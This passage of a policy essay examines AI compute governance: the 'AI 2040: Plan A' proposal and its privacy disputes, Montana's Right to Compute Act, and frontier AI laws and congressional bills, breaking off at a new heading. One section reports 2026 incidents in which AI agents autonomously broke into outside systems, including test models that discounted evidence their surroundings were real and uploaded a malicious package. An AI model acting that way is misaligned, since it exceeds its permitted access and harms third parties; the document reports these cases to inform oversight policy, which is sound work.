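Plan A would leave ordinary devices alone at first, but it says when governments might have to restrict them. Alexander reports the plan's estimate that training one frontier model would require linking 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, or 400 to 800 million if eight billion are in use. He can barely imagine even the Chinese government assembling that many, and he doesn't think it could do so secretly.

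The number is so high because each home device has little memory, and training requires the devices to exchange data constantly over slow connections. Even with AI chips, the largest training run on scattered machines had reached about 0.1 percent of frontier scale when Alexander wrote.

The authors' worry is an economic boom. If AI made factories far more productive, they might turn out so many phones and laptops that one group could gather enough computing power without anyone noticing. The plan would consider restrictions if production seemed likely to reach about twice current levels. At present growth rates, that would happen in the mid-2030s. Governments would have two options:

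- **Tradable caps.** Governments would limit the amount of consumer hardware and issue permits up to that limit. A manufacturer that wanted to sell more would buy permits from another, and customers would pay higher prices.
- **Redesigned chips.** Manufacturers would build phones and laptops that can't train AI, and could sell as many as they liked.

They could also combine the two, so that the cap applied only to devices without the redesigned chips.

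Alexander stresses that nobody would take away existing devices or need a license to buy a new one. He thinks a redesign is more likely than a cap, and that after a redesign "there would be no taxes or limits at all". But redesign is the more serious restriction on general-purpose computing, because a redesigned chip would block or slow some programs in every new device, whatever the owner was willing to pay, while a tax would only make the device more expensive.

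It is also unclear how anyone would build such a chip. Training a model and running it use the same kind of multiplication, so engineers can't just leave training out. They could limit how fast devices exchange data, as RAND suggested for data centers. But a network of phones is already slow, so the limit would have to be below the speed of an ordinary internet connection. They could instead design the chip to detect patterns typical of training, but cryptocurrency miners got around a similar check on Nvidia's cards. Either method could also stop a student from training a small model on a laptop. In practice, a chip that "can't train AI" would probably still be able to, but too slowly to be worthwhile.

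Production is also an incomplete warning sign, because better training methods would increase the danger even if no additional phones were sold. The 5 to 10 percent estimate assumes current methods. If better methods cut the computation needed by two-thirds each year, the rate that MIRI's drafters cite, then after four years 5 to 10 million devices could train a model that matches today's frontier model. Criminals have hijacked millions of computers at once before.

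AI 2040: Plan A tries to slow the improvement of training methods, but publishing research makes secret projects easier. It roughly estimates that 67 percent of new methods would leak under full transparency, compared with 14 percent if researchers worked in sealed sites. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's launch post, a critic called for penalties for researchers who share advances. A co-author replied that restricting speech is generally bad and would probably make public debate about AI's risks worse, but did not rule out doing so.

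Alexander also distinguishes too sharply between AI chips and consumer hardware. He says that a device costing less than $40,000, his price for an H100, doesn't contain an AI chip. But an RTX 5090 gaming card cost under $2,500 and is equivalent to about 0.42 H100s. Its owner would need to know whether it counted as an AI chip.

Under the plan, production of monitored AI chips could grow fourfold a year while governments held consumer hardware near twice its current level. People's own computers would make up a shrinking share of the world's computing power, and anyone who wanted advanced AI would have to use a monitored data center.

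### No new open-weight models after 2030

After 2030, the United States and China would stop companies from training new open-weight models. People could keep the models they had, and nobody would search their computers. Alexander says this would be a real loss of freedom but suspects it may be a small one. Recent open-weight models cost over $100 million to train, and if a model costs $10 billion in 2030, companies may not want to give it away. But if companies would stop releasing open-weight models anyway, the ban would prevent little misuse.

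"AI 2040: Plan A" would have companies publish their methods so that any company with enough chips could build a comparable model. It predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. That would keep one company from controlling the frontier, but it wouldn't help someone with a single gaming card, who can run a finished model but can't train one from published methods.

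*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* defends this choice by arguing that training code and data reveal more about a hidden agenda than weights do, and that stripping the safeguards from a finished model takes far less computing than training a new one. The $200 retraining of Llama 2 Chat supports the second point, but the first is more doubtful. One commenter would rather have the weights, because more of today's methods for examining a model rely on them, and one of the authors then acknowledged that most of the training data wouldn't be public.

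Alexander also worries that a government might adopt the ban on open weights, which concentrates power, without the publication rule that spreads it.

### Alexander's comparison with controlled medicines

Some critics called the plan an "Orwellian dystopia". In response, Alexander distinguishes the direct effect of a rule from the effects of enforcing it. A ban on cocaine keeps the drug from people who want it, but enforcing the ban has also led to no-knock raids and helped create the cartels. He argues that chip rules would work more like American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall.

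The factories that make those medicines and the pharmacies that sell them are registered and inspected. Pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors in the state can check. Alexander admits that this causes a lot of aggravation for doctors and patients, including occasional severe shortages. But a month's supply of Xanax costs $14, and people who don't need the medicines hardly notice the rules. AI chips come from fewer factories, which should be easier to supervise.

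He concedes three costs:

- The chip industry would go from about average to the 95th percentile of American industries in how strictly the government regulates it. This is a guess, and his own first estimate was the 75th percentile.
- Governments might tax consumer hardware for a time, until manufacturers could redesign their chips.
- Companies would stop training new open-weight models.

The comparison is convincing for chip factories and their large customers, but less so for people who use AI. A pharmacy's record shows that someone bought Xanax, but a record of their prompts could reveal their illnesses, business plans and political views. A foreign government could also switch off a country's AI chips, which it can't do with medicines. If ordinary phones became dangerous enough to control, officials would have to deal with billions of owners, and the rules would be more like the ban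 on cocaine.

Alexander also accuses the critics of inconsistency. He points out that the Trump administration introduced comparable chip rules in January 2026, including identity checks on buyers' own customers, and that hardly anyone protested. But those rules were conditions on exports, and the lack of protest may mean only that few people had heard of them.

Alexander's other example is a February 2026 shooting in Canada that killed eight people. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months earlier, and about a dozen employees had reportedly debated whether to tell the police. Chatbot conversations aren't private today, and Alexander says Plan A would fix this because it calls for zero data retention in consumer AI.

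### Who could read the prompts

1a3orn thinks that promise covers very little. The plan would put taps on a data center's optical cables to record the data going in and out, in order to show that the data center isn't secretly training a model. 1a3orn takes this to mean that governments would have physical access to readable prompts and answers. If people come to use AI for most of their work, those records would cover most of economic and political life.

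According to 1a3orn, the plan sets three worldwide caps on computing for inference:

| Type of use | Cap in H100-equivalents | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention for consumers | 100,000 | 0.0001 percent |
| "Probabilistic" zero data retention | 100 million | 0.1 percent |
| No zero data retention | 100 billion | 99.9 percent |

"Probabilistic" presumably means that providers would keep a random sample of conversations. The shares apply only if the world reaches all three caps, which would take years. But even in 2032, the fully private allowance for the whole world would be 1/50,000 of the American limit.

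The allowance is less negligible in absolute terms. If one H100 running a small model produces 2,000 tokens a second across all its users, 100,000 H100s would produce about 17 trillion tokens a day, or roughly 2,200 for each of eight billion people. That is half the length of the answer that Willison's home model took three minutes to write. That share would let each person have a short private conversation every day, but not run an agent for hours.

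The private models would also be weaker, because the authors' transparency plan allows true zero data retention only for models behind the frontier. Those models would still refuse some requests and screen for misuse. AI used in dangerous fields, such as research relevant to engineered pandemics, would have to keep logs.

1a3orn's main complaint is that zero data retention is a "completely detachable part of the plan". Either country can halt the other's chips if the other breaks the rules on training, but the plan provides no comparable response if a country starts reading its own citizens' prompts. 1a3orn writes that the authors "have a hope, which is not a plan." Alexander has a similar worry about the publication rule, since in both cases a government could keep the controls and drop the protection meant to accompany them.

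### The authors' reply that the alternatives are worse

One of the authors answered 1a3orn by comparing the plan with the alternatives the group had considered. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, summarizes these alternatives. Under Plan B, the United States sabotages rival projects to gain time. Under Plan C, it uses up its lead on safety work, and under Plan D, it simply races. Plan S shuts down advanced AI research.

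The author argued that surveillance would be an even greater danger under Plans B, C or D than under Plan A, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would know less about how they trained and regulated it. The author thought only Plan S could plausibly be called less frightening. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* questions even that, arguing that slowing research tenfold would probably take "fairly massive and intrusive" surveillance.

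The same author made a larger concession, that Plan A "would still work OK" without the ban on open-weight models and with a much larger share of AI use under zero data retention. When a commenter warned that terrorists would then engineer pandemics, an author agreed that this would probably happen eventually, but hoped that defenses built in the early 2030s would prevent the worst outcomes. Dropping the ban might therefore leave the deal on superintelligence intact while increasing the danger from misuse.

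Séb Krier, who works for an AI company, raised a related objection, that the whole system of checks would detect a country cheating on the deal but wouldn't stop a government from abusing its new powers. The authors replied that the US government can already look inside data centers, and that the president can use emergency powers over companies or block a model with export controls. In their view, the taps would spread power by letting the public and other governments see what American officials can already see.

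This is a reasonable reply about training, since a published training run is harder to misuse in secret. It doesn't work for private conversations, because people gain no power when a second government can read their prompts. In the discussion below the reply, an author acknowledged that Plan A would involve governments in AI more than they are now, and called this a "genuine downside" for anyone who expects government involvement to go badly.

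### Facts and values in the dispute

Part of the disagreement is about how much access governments already have. Officials can order an AI company to hand over stored conversations, so customers of hosted models already have limited privacy. But one commenter on 1a3orn's post pointed out that American officials normally need a good reason to suspect that the records contain evidence of wrongdoing. To get around that requirement, they would have to lie to the company. A direct connection to the hardware would remove the company's chance to object. Whether Plan A creates such a connection depends on how engineers build the taps, so a working design could settle much of this point.

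The two sides also have to guess what would happen without the plan. If governments are going to ban capable open-weight models anyway, Plan A takes away little that people would otherwise keep. 1a3orn agrees that such models are unlikely to remain available throughout a rapid advance in AI, and expects governments to ban them too early.

The rest of the dispute is about values. 1a3orn denies that a loss becomes acceptable just because it is likely, and asks why privacy should be "the kind of issue where it's correct to fold". AI 2040: Plan A judges its proposal against the futures it considers realistic, and by that standard a modest improvement is enough. Better forecasts wouldn't resolve this, because both sides could agree on what will probably happen and still disagree about whether to support the plan.

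They also disagree about how much a privacy option is worth if few people use it. 1a3orn compares open-weight models to strong encryption. If a fair number of ordinary people use encryption, using it doesn't mark someone as a suspect, and everyone else can switch to it if they become a target. One of the plan's defenders called the loss of these models real but was unsure how important the option is for people who don't use it. That judgment depends partly on how likely readers think their own government is to turn against them.

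### Making the privacy promise enforceable

Inspectors don't have to read prompts to check a data center. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a method that works roughly like this:

1. Taps record the data that enters and leaves the chips.
2. The operator keeps the readable record and gives the inspector only signed hashes. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that doesn't reveal the data but would change if the operator altered it.
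3. The inspector later picks some of the records at random.
4. The operator puts those records into a secure system, which checks whether the work followed the rules.

The operator might try to send data past the taps, for example by hiding it in the timing of signals. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a device to prevent this without requiring the two sides to trust the same processor.

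Random checks can also be rare. If the inspector tests a share s of the records and the operator has falsified n of them, the chance of missing every false one is (1 − s)^n. Suppose a secret training run requires 5 million false records. An inspector who tested one record in a million would miss the run less than 1 percent of the time. At that rate, someone who had ten conversations a day could expect the inspector to pick one about once every 270 years.

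This design would keep Chinese inspectors from reading American conversations and American inspectors from reading Chinese ones. It would do much less to protect people from their own government, because the operator still holds the readable record and has to obey local law. Keeping that record also conflicts with zero data retention, because a provider that stores no conversations can't show any to an inspector. One compromise would be to encrypt the records, let the inspector choose a sample within a day, and delete the rest.

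The deal could also make privacy one of the rules that inspectors check. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* notes that data from the taps could help prove that nobody is using approved models for forbidden purposes, such as domestic mass surveillance. If the deal made secretly reading prompts a violation, like a forbidden training run, each country could challenge the other over it. But this would cover only what happens inside the monitored data centers, and neither government has much reason to defend the other's citizens. One commenter on 1a3orn's post expects the governments to agree on a version of the plan without zero data retention, because that version would give both of them more power.

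Enforcement would therefore need people outside the two governments. Courts could require a warrant for each request and let users sue over violations, though this would help little in China, where judges answer to the Communist Party. Another commenter expects European governments to demand strict audits because they will want to use AI to process state secrets. 1a3orn doubts that foreign customers would get the same protection.

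Users would have the most leverage if they could stop using services the government can monitor. If people can run new open-weight models on their own machines, or on servers rented from a company they trust, a government that abandons zero data retention can't monitor some of the people it wants to watch. Dropping the open-weight ban would therefore give users more leverage than raising the cap on private use, because a government can lower a cap again but can't recall models that people have already downloaded. The drawback is that it also couldn't recall dangerous models.

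## Montana's Right to Compute Act: a legal test for restrictions

Courts can protect computer owners from a government only if the law gives judges grounds to strike down a restriction. In April 2025, Montana became the first state to adopt a general test for restrictions on computing. Its Right to Compute Act requires state and local governments to justify them under the standard that American courts mostly reserve for fundamental rights, such as freedom of speech.

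Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican state senator, sponsored the bill. Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation* traces the idea to earlier campaigns for the right to use cryptography and mine cryptocurrency. The bill came from the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank in Montana, partly in response to the more than 600 AI bills that state lawmakers had introduced the year before.

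### What the law covers

The act's central provision is a single sentence in Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025). It requires state and local government restrictions on the lawful private ownership or use of computational resources to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. The Montana Legislature's first draft limited that interest to "public health or safety". The final law doesn't, so a government can also cite other aims, such as preventing fraud.

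In Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025), "computational resources" covers "any tools, technologies, systems, or infrastructure" that facilitate computing or the storage, transmission or use of information. That includes gaming cards, open-weight models and data centers and, read literally, even manual tools such as an abacus.

The Act applies to restrictions that the state, its counties, its cities and other local bodies impose through laws, rules, permits, tests and administrative practices. It doesn't cover companies, so Apple's and Google's locks on phone apps are unaffected. It also doesn't bind the federal government. Federal law overrides state law under the US Constitution, and Montana Code Annotated's *Preemption by federal law* (2025) confirms that the Act doesn't displace federal law. If Congress required location checks on every gaming card, people in Montana would have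 to comply.

A compelling interest must be "of the highest order in protecting the public", and the government must have no less restrictive way to achieve it. The law gives four examples of such interests: requiring a risk policy for AI-run infrastructure, acting against fraud, protecting people from those who knowingly spread harmful deepfakes, and preventing nuisances from data centers. None concerns dangerous AI models, but the list isn't exhaustive. The preamble to the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) also acknowledges industry leaders' concern that some uses of powerful computing "may pose a high risk to public health and safety". A court would readily accept that preventing an engineered pandemic is a compelling interest.

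For now, the Act constrains agencies, counties and cities much more than it constrains the legislature that passed it. Because it is an ordinary statute, lawmakers can repeal it or pass a new restriction that expressly overrides it. The sponsors tried to give it a firmer basis. Montana Code Annotated's *Legislative findings* (2025) declares that the property and free-expression clauses of Montana's constitution already "embody" a right to own and use computers. If the state's supreme court agreed, no later statute could take that right away, but the legislature's reading of the constitution does not bind the court.

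The act also contains no penalty and no clause that lets people sue. An owner would probably have to use the state's general procedure for asking a court to declare a rule invalid.

### AI in control of a power plant

The Act places one duty on AI users, which applies when a "critical" AI system wholly or partly controls a critical infrastructure facility. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) counts 22 categories of these facilities, including power plants, water systems and telephone networks.

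Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires the operator to write a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognized standard, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI framework. The operator must write the policy only "after deploying the system", has no deadline, and doesn't have to show it to anyone. A plan written to meet federal requirements is enough.

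The original bill, MultiState reports, would have required operators to be able to disable the AI's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time. Lawmakers removed that requirement, which was the part of the bill closest to AI safety researchers' worry about systems that people can't stop.

The definition of a critical system narrows the duty further. The system must make a "consequential decision" or be a substantial factor in one, but the Act doesn't define "consequential decision". The definition also excludes technology that communicates in natural language to answer questions or generate content, provided its terms of use prohibit unlawful content. Lawmakers probably meant to exclude chatbots, but companies now build agents from the same language models, so an operator whose agent sent commands to a power station could try to claim the exclusion.

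### How skeptical a court should be

When someone challenges a law, an American court first decides how skeptically to review it, and that choice often determines the outcome. Courts use three main tests.

| Test | Where courts usually apply it | Purpose the government needs | How well the rule must fit the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | Most economic rules | Any legitimate one | A rational connection |
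| Intermediate scrutiny | Rules that affect speech, but not because of its content | An important one | Must not burden much more speech than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Rules that target speech for its content, and limits on other fundamental rights | A compelling one | Narrow, with no less restrictive rule that would work as well |

Under rational basis review, a challenger must show that the rule has no conceivable justification. In 1955 the US Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription. The justices thought the law might be needless and wasteful in many cases, but they could imagine reasons for it, and it didn't matter whether those were the legislature's real reasons.

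Under strict scrutiny, the government has to prove that a restriction is justified. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. The state cited studies linking the games to aggression, but the Court found that they showed correlation rather than causation and that the measured effects were small. California had also not restricted other violent media. Montana's phrase "demonstrably necessary" could lead judges to examine studies of AI risk in the same way.

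Governments sometimes win under strict scrutiny. The law professor Adam Winkler found that federal courts upheld about 30 percent of the rules they reviewed under it between 1990 and 2003. Judges may also accept a forecast when the danger is grave. In 2010 the Supreme Court applied a demanding test to a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills, and upheld it largely on the government's prediction of harm. But that was a federal judgment about national security, and a state agency's forecast about AI would probably get less deference.

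A rule about gaming cards would normally have to pass only the rational basis test, because it regulates the sale and ownership of a product. Montana's Act subjects it to strict scrutiny instead.

### When code counts as speech

Supporters present the Act as an extension of free speech. Schmauch, in *Groundbreaking ‘Right to Compute’ legislation signed into law*, quotes the claim that "Computation is speech" from a Republican news release. Federal courts have accepted that claim only in part, mostly in cases that grew out of the encryption and copyright disputes of the 1990s.

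As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government told him he needed an arms license to publish it. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court that covers Montana ruled for him, two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express ideas, and that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion. *Bernstein* is influential but not binding, because the court withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never took place.

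Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials let him export a printed book chapter containing code, but not the same code in electronic form. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that the government can regulate what code does if the rule passes intermediate scrutiny.

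That distinction decided *Universal City Studios v. Corley* in 2001. Film studios sued Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, under section 1201 for posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The appeals court agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order barring him from posting or linking to it, because the order was aimed at the program's ability to unlock discs, not at any idea it expressed. A year earlier, the same court had denied protection to software that gave customers signals to buy and sell currency futures, because they were meant to follow the signals mechanically.

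These cases are hard to apply to AI weights. Researchers read and discuss training code, much as cryptographers discussed Snuffle, but nobody reads billions of weights to learn their author's ideas. Publishing weights has a better claim to protection than running a model in private because it gives other researchers something to study. Even if courts treat both as speech, *Corley* suggests that a rule aimed at what a model can do would face only intermediate scrutiny. The Montana Act avoids this question because it protects hardware and working software whether or not they express anything.

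### Three invented rules

Suppose a Montana agency adopts three rules under powers it already has, each meant to prevent an AI-assisted pandemic.

The first requires everyone who owns a gaming card to register its serial number with their name and address. A court would probably apply the test, because keeping an unregistered card would be an offense and the Act covers permits and conditions, though the agency might argue that the rule restricts nothing since owners can keep using their cards. The agency would probably lose. A register shows who owns a card but not what the card is running, and almost everyone on it would be a gamer. Someone planning an attack could buy a card in Idaho and never register it. Requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA would address the danger more directly and burden far fewer people. Montana's constitution also has a privacy clause with its own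 compelling-interest test, which the register might fail. Under rational-basis review, by contrast, the rule would almost certainly survive, because the list might someday help the police.

A rule on large training runs has a much better chance. It might require any company training a model in Montana with more than 10^26 FLOP to notify the state and hand over its safety test results. The company could start without approval, so a court might find that the rule doesn't restrict computing at all. If the court did apply the test, the agency could point out that the rule covers a handful of very large companies and leaves them free to train what they like. The agency would still need evidence that the reports help, which would be harder to provide if companies already filed the same information elsewhere.

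The reporting rule could also conflict with the First Amendment, which limits a government's power to force people to speak. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers Montana blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined hate speech and misinformation. A duty to report the size of a training run is safer from such a challenge than a duty to give an opinion on how dangerous the model is. If the agency could refuse permission to train, as inspectors could under MIRI's draft treaty, the rule would be far harder to defend under the Act.

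The third rule bans people from running one named open-weight model at home. The agency might argue that once the ban exists, running the model is no longer a "lawful purpose", so the Act doesn't apply. A court would probably reject that argument, because it would exempt any ban from the test.

The result would then depend on the evidence of what the model can do. If the model were only good at hacking, the agency would probably lose, because hacking is already a crime, defenders use the same models, and an attacker can rent a server in another state. If careful tests showed that the model could guide a novice through building a pathogen, the state's interest would be as strong as any, and punishing an attacker afterward would not make up for failing to prevent the attack.

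Even then the agency would have to explain how the ban would work, since owners could hide the file or alter the model slightly. Scanning every computer would catch more offenders, but searching everyone's computer to find a few is hard to call narrowly tailored. Bostrom's calculation also implies that a ban that missed many dangerous users would do little good. The ban might survive if judges trusted the agency's forecast, and it would be more likely to survive under the intermediate scrutiny of *Corley*.

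### Data centers and the first likely test

As of December 2026, no court appears to have upheld or struck down a restriction under the Act. The first case may well concern data centers rather than home computers. In July 2026, Missoula County paused new AI data centers for a year to study their effects (Volheim, *Missoula County officially adopts data-center moratorium*).

A developer who sued could argue that limits on noise or electricity use would have been less restrictive than a halt. The county could cite the Act's example of preventing data center nuisances. It could also argue that the Act protects the use of computational resources "by its owner", and that an unbuilt data center has no owner yet. The legislature may step in before a court does. County commissioner Slotnick described the legislature's "proud tradition of undoing what Missoula County has done", according to News From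 The States.

The group 406 People First is trying to put limits on data center construction to a local vote in Butte. An August lawsuit concerned the deadline for collecting signatures (Drew, 2026, *Citizens group gets temporary reprieve in Butte-Silver Bow data center lawsuit*). If voters approved the limits, a challenger would have to persuade a court that they were "enacted by a government entity", as the Act requires.

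Montana's older law on cryptocurrency mining, *Right to mine digital assets* (Montana Code Annotated, 2025), flatly forbids local governments to keep mining businesses out of industrial zones. A county can tell from that rule what it may do, but under the Right to Compute Act it has to guess how a judge will weigh the evidence.

### Other states

Montana's law has not spread far. Arizona enacted a narrower one the same month, which only stops local governments from restricting people's use of computing power at home. New Hampshire lawmakers rejected a constitutional amendment in 2025. The state's House then approved a statute unanimously, according to ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026). But the bill went to interim study after a Senate vote in May 2026 and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

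An Ohio committee approved an amended bill on June 10, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025), but the full House had not passed it by August. It will expire at the end of December unless both chambers pass it. South Carolina's bill was still in committee in March 2026, and the two-year session has since ended. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reported that an Idaho bill had failed in committee and that South Dakota was considering one.

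Many states have moved the other way on data centers. Tech Policy Press (2026) counted 28 new state data center laws by the middle of the year, many of which give states more control over building and running the centers.

### Harmful conduct or dangerous tools

Supporters want the law to punish harmful uses of computers rather than restrict the computers themselves. Barkley and Chinault, of the Abundance Institute, a group that promotes new technology, argue that fraud and theft remain crimes whatever tools people use. They would call it an infringement if a family needed special approval because its home AI system was "too powerful". They also object to rules that apply only above a compute threshold, because a threshold set for the largest developers is easy to lower later. MIRI's drafters already mention halving their limit of 16 chips, which gives this objection some support.

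Punishing conduct works well when the harm is limited and the police can find the offender. It is much less effective against catastrophic harm, which AI safety researchers want to prevent. The Act doesn't rule out preventive restrictions, but it puts the burden of proof on the government at a time when the evidence consists mostly of laboratory tests and forecasts.

Critics think large companies will benefit most. Gizmodo notes that Montana's law is nearly identical to a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts legislation for state lawmakers. It adds that such bills are appearing as technology companies spend billions on data centers. ALEC's lobbying arm, ALEC Action, replies that the right to compute is not a "carveout" for AI companies and that states can still act against scams, deepfakes and nuisances.

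The Act's wording supports the critics on one point, because it protects anyone who privately owns computational resources, whether a company with 100,000 chips or a family with one. Barkley and Chinault themselves say that a right to compute would give people in Colorado, including small businesses, a defense against that state's AI law, which was written to protect consumers. Companies also have more money for lawsuits, and a county that can't afford to defend a rule in court may never adopt it.

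Arizona's statute suggests a compromise, because it protects computing at home without giving data centers the same defense. A legislature could adapt Montana's test in the same way, requiring strict scrutiny for limits on personal devices and a more lenient test for limits on large clusters. The family's home AI system would keep its protection, and the state could more easily justify requiring reports on the largest training runs.

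## Rules aimed at AI systems and their developers

Only a few companies can train a frontier model, so a government can regulate those companies without restricting everyone else's computers. The European Union, California and New York have passed such laws. None of them limits which programs a laptop may run or who may buy a graphics card.

### How the laws choose developers

Lawmakers use compute as a rough guide to a model's abilities because a company knows roughly how much a training run will need before it starts. Selecting models by ability would be ideal, but Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that people often discover a model's abilities only after a company has trained or even released it. Using compute also limits the burden of regulation. Belfield expected only a few companies to be capable of frontier runs, once or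 twice a year, and thought that complying would add only a small fraction to the cost of developing a model.

| Law | Developers covered | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those offering a model in the EU that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train | Test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights, report serious incidents | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
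| California's SB 53 | Those training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

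EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm to health, safety or society, but the developer can try to persuade the European Commission otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its test results or its number of users. It can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

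In 2024, before California adopted its law, the legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have prohibited companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a state board to oversee them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), he agreed that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but stressed the difficulty of making rules with so little evidence.

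SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, is partly a way to collect that evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that companies design and disclose their own safety practices, while government bodies check their claims. The law also strengthens protection for employees who report dangers, according to TechBriefly (2025). The law addresses catastrophes, defined as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

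New York's legislature passed a bill closer to SB 1047, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that made it resemble SB 53 and signed it in December 2025. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both state laws mainly require disclosure. A company that describes its precautions honestly, follows them and reports its accidents can release a dangerous model without breaking either law.

In a September 2026 letter, a coalition that includes Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate for binding standards set by the government instead of the companies, arguing that transparency is not enough without them.

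### When the harm starts inside the company

The coalition's main evidence was a series of incidents that summer in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems. In July, OpenAI models hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes the hack as inadvertent and autonomous. A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Information Age reported that the Australian government didn't learn of the breach until September.

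Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own. It was testing the hacking skills of its Claude models and told them they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet. The models broke into real systems, and one uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

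A lock on phones or gaming cards would have made no difference in Anthropic's tests. The company was running its own models, so a customer identity check would have found nothing wrong. The chips would also have passed a location check, because they were where they were supposed to be.

The state laws also fit these cases poorly. California requires a report when a developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured, when a catastrophic risk leads to harm, or when a model deceives its developer in a way that shows an increased risk of catastrophe. A break-in that exposes data but injures nobody may meet none of these conditions. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using models internally, but these cover forecasts more than accidents.

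The coalition's letter therefore asked for independent examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally". The July bill that Law360 describes would go further in an emergency by letting the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of an AI system it considered capable of catastrophic harm.

### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three broader proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

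| Proposal | Who tests the models | How the government controls them |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | It can block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |

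The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that this version would have set uniform national standards to keep rules from varying by state. Trahan's revision would leave stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte hasn't formally joined it.

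The July version also selected developers partly by spending. Only companies that had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years would have needed an annual independent audit. A sponsor quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte said this would spare smaller companies unnecessary red tape. A spending test also keeps a large company from escaping the rule by finding a cheaper way to train one model, because the test counts everything the company spends on AI development.

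Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. In September, he had called putting independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

The SAFE AI draft addresses the summer's incidents most directly, because its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the draft's three sponsors, cited models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems." The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so Hugging Face could presumably have claimed its losses from OpenAI. But Anthropic's break-ins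 happened during testing. A government evaluator who made the same configuration mistake would get the same result, so the evaluators would need strict rules for isolating the models they test.

SAFE is also the only one of the three that would let a regulator slow AI development. The regulator could make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or limit the inputs to development, and keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say these powers would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. Limits on inputs such as computing power would be easier to enforce than limits on capability, because inspectors can count chips but disagree about how to score a model. Input limits would also be close to what the treaty proposals call for, but would cover only American companies.

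The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as SAFE became law, but most of SAFE's other measures would not start for 18 months. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by four to ten months, depending on the test. If that gap holds, anyone with a suitable server could run the equivalent of today's best closed models before the government's evaluators started work.

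### The order against Claude Fable

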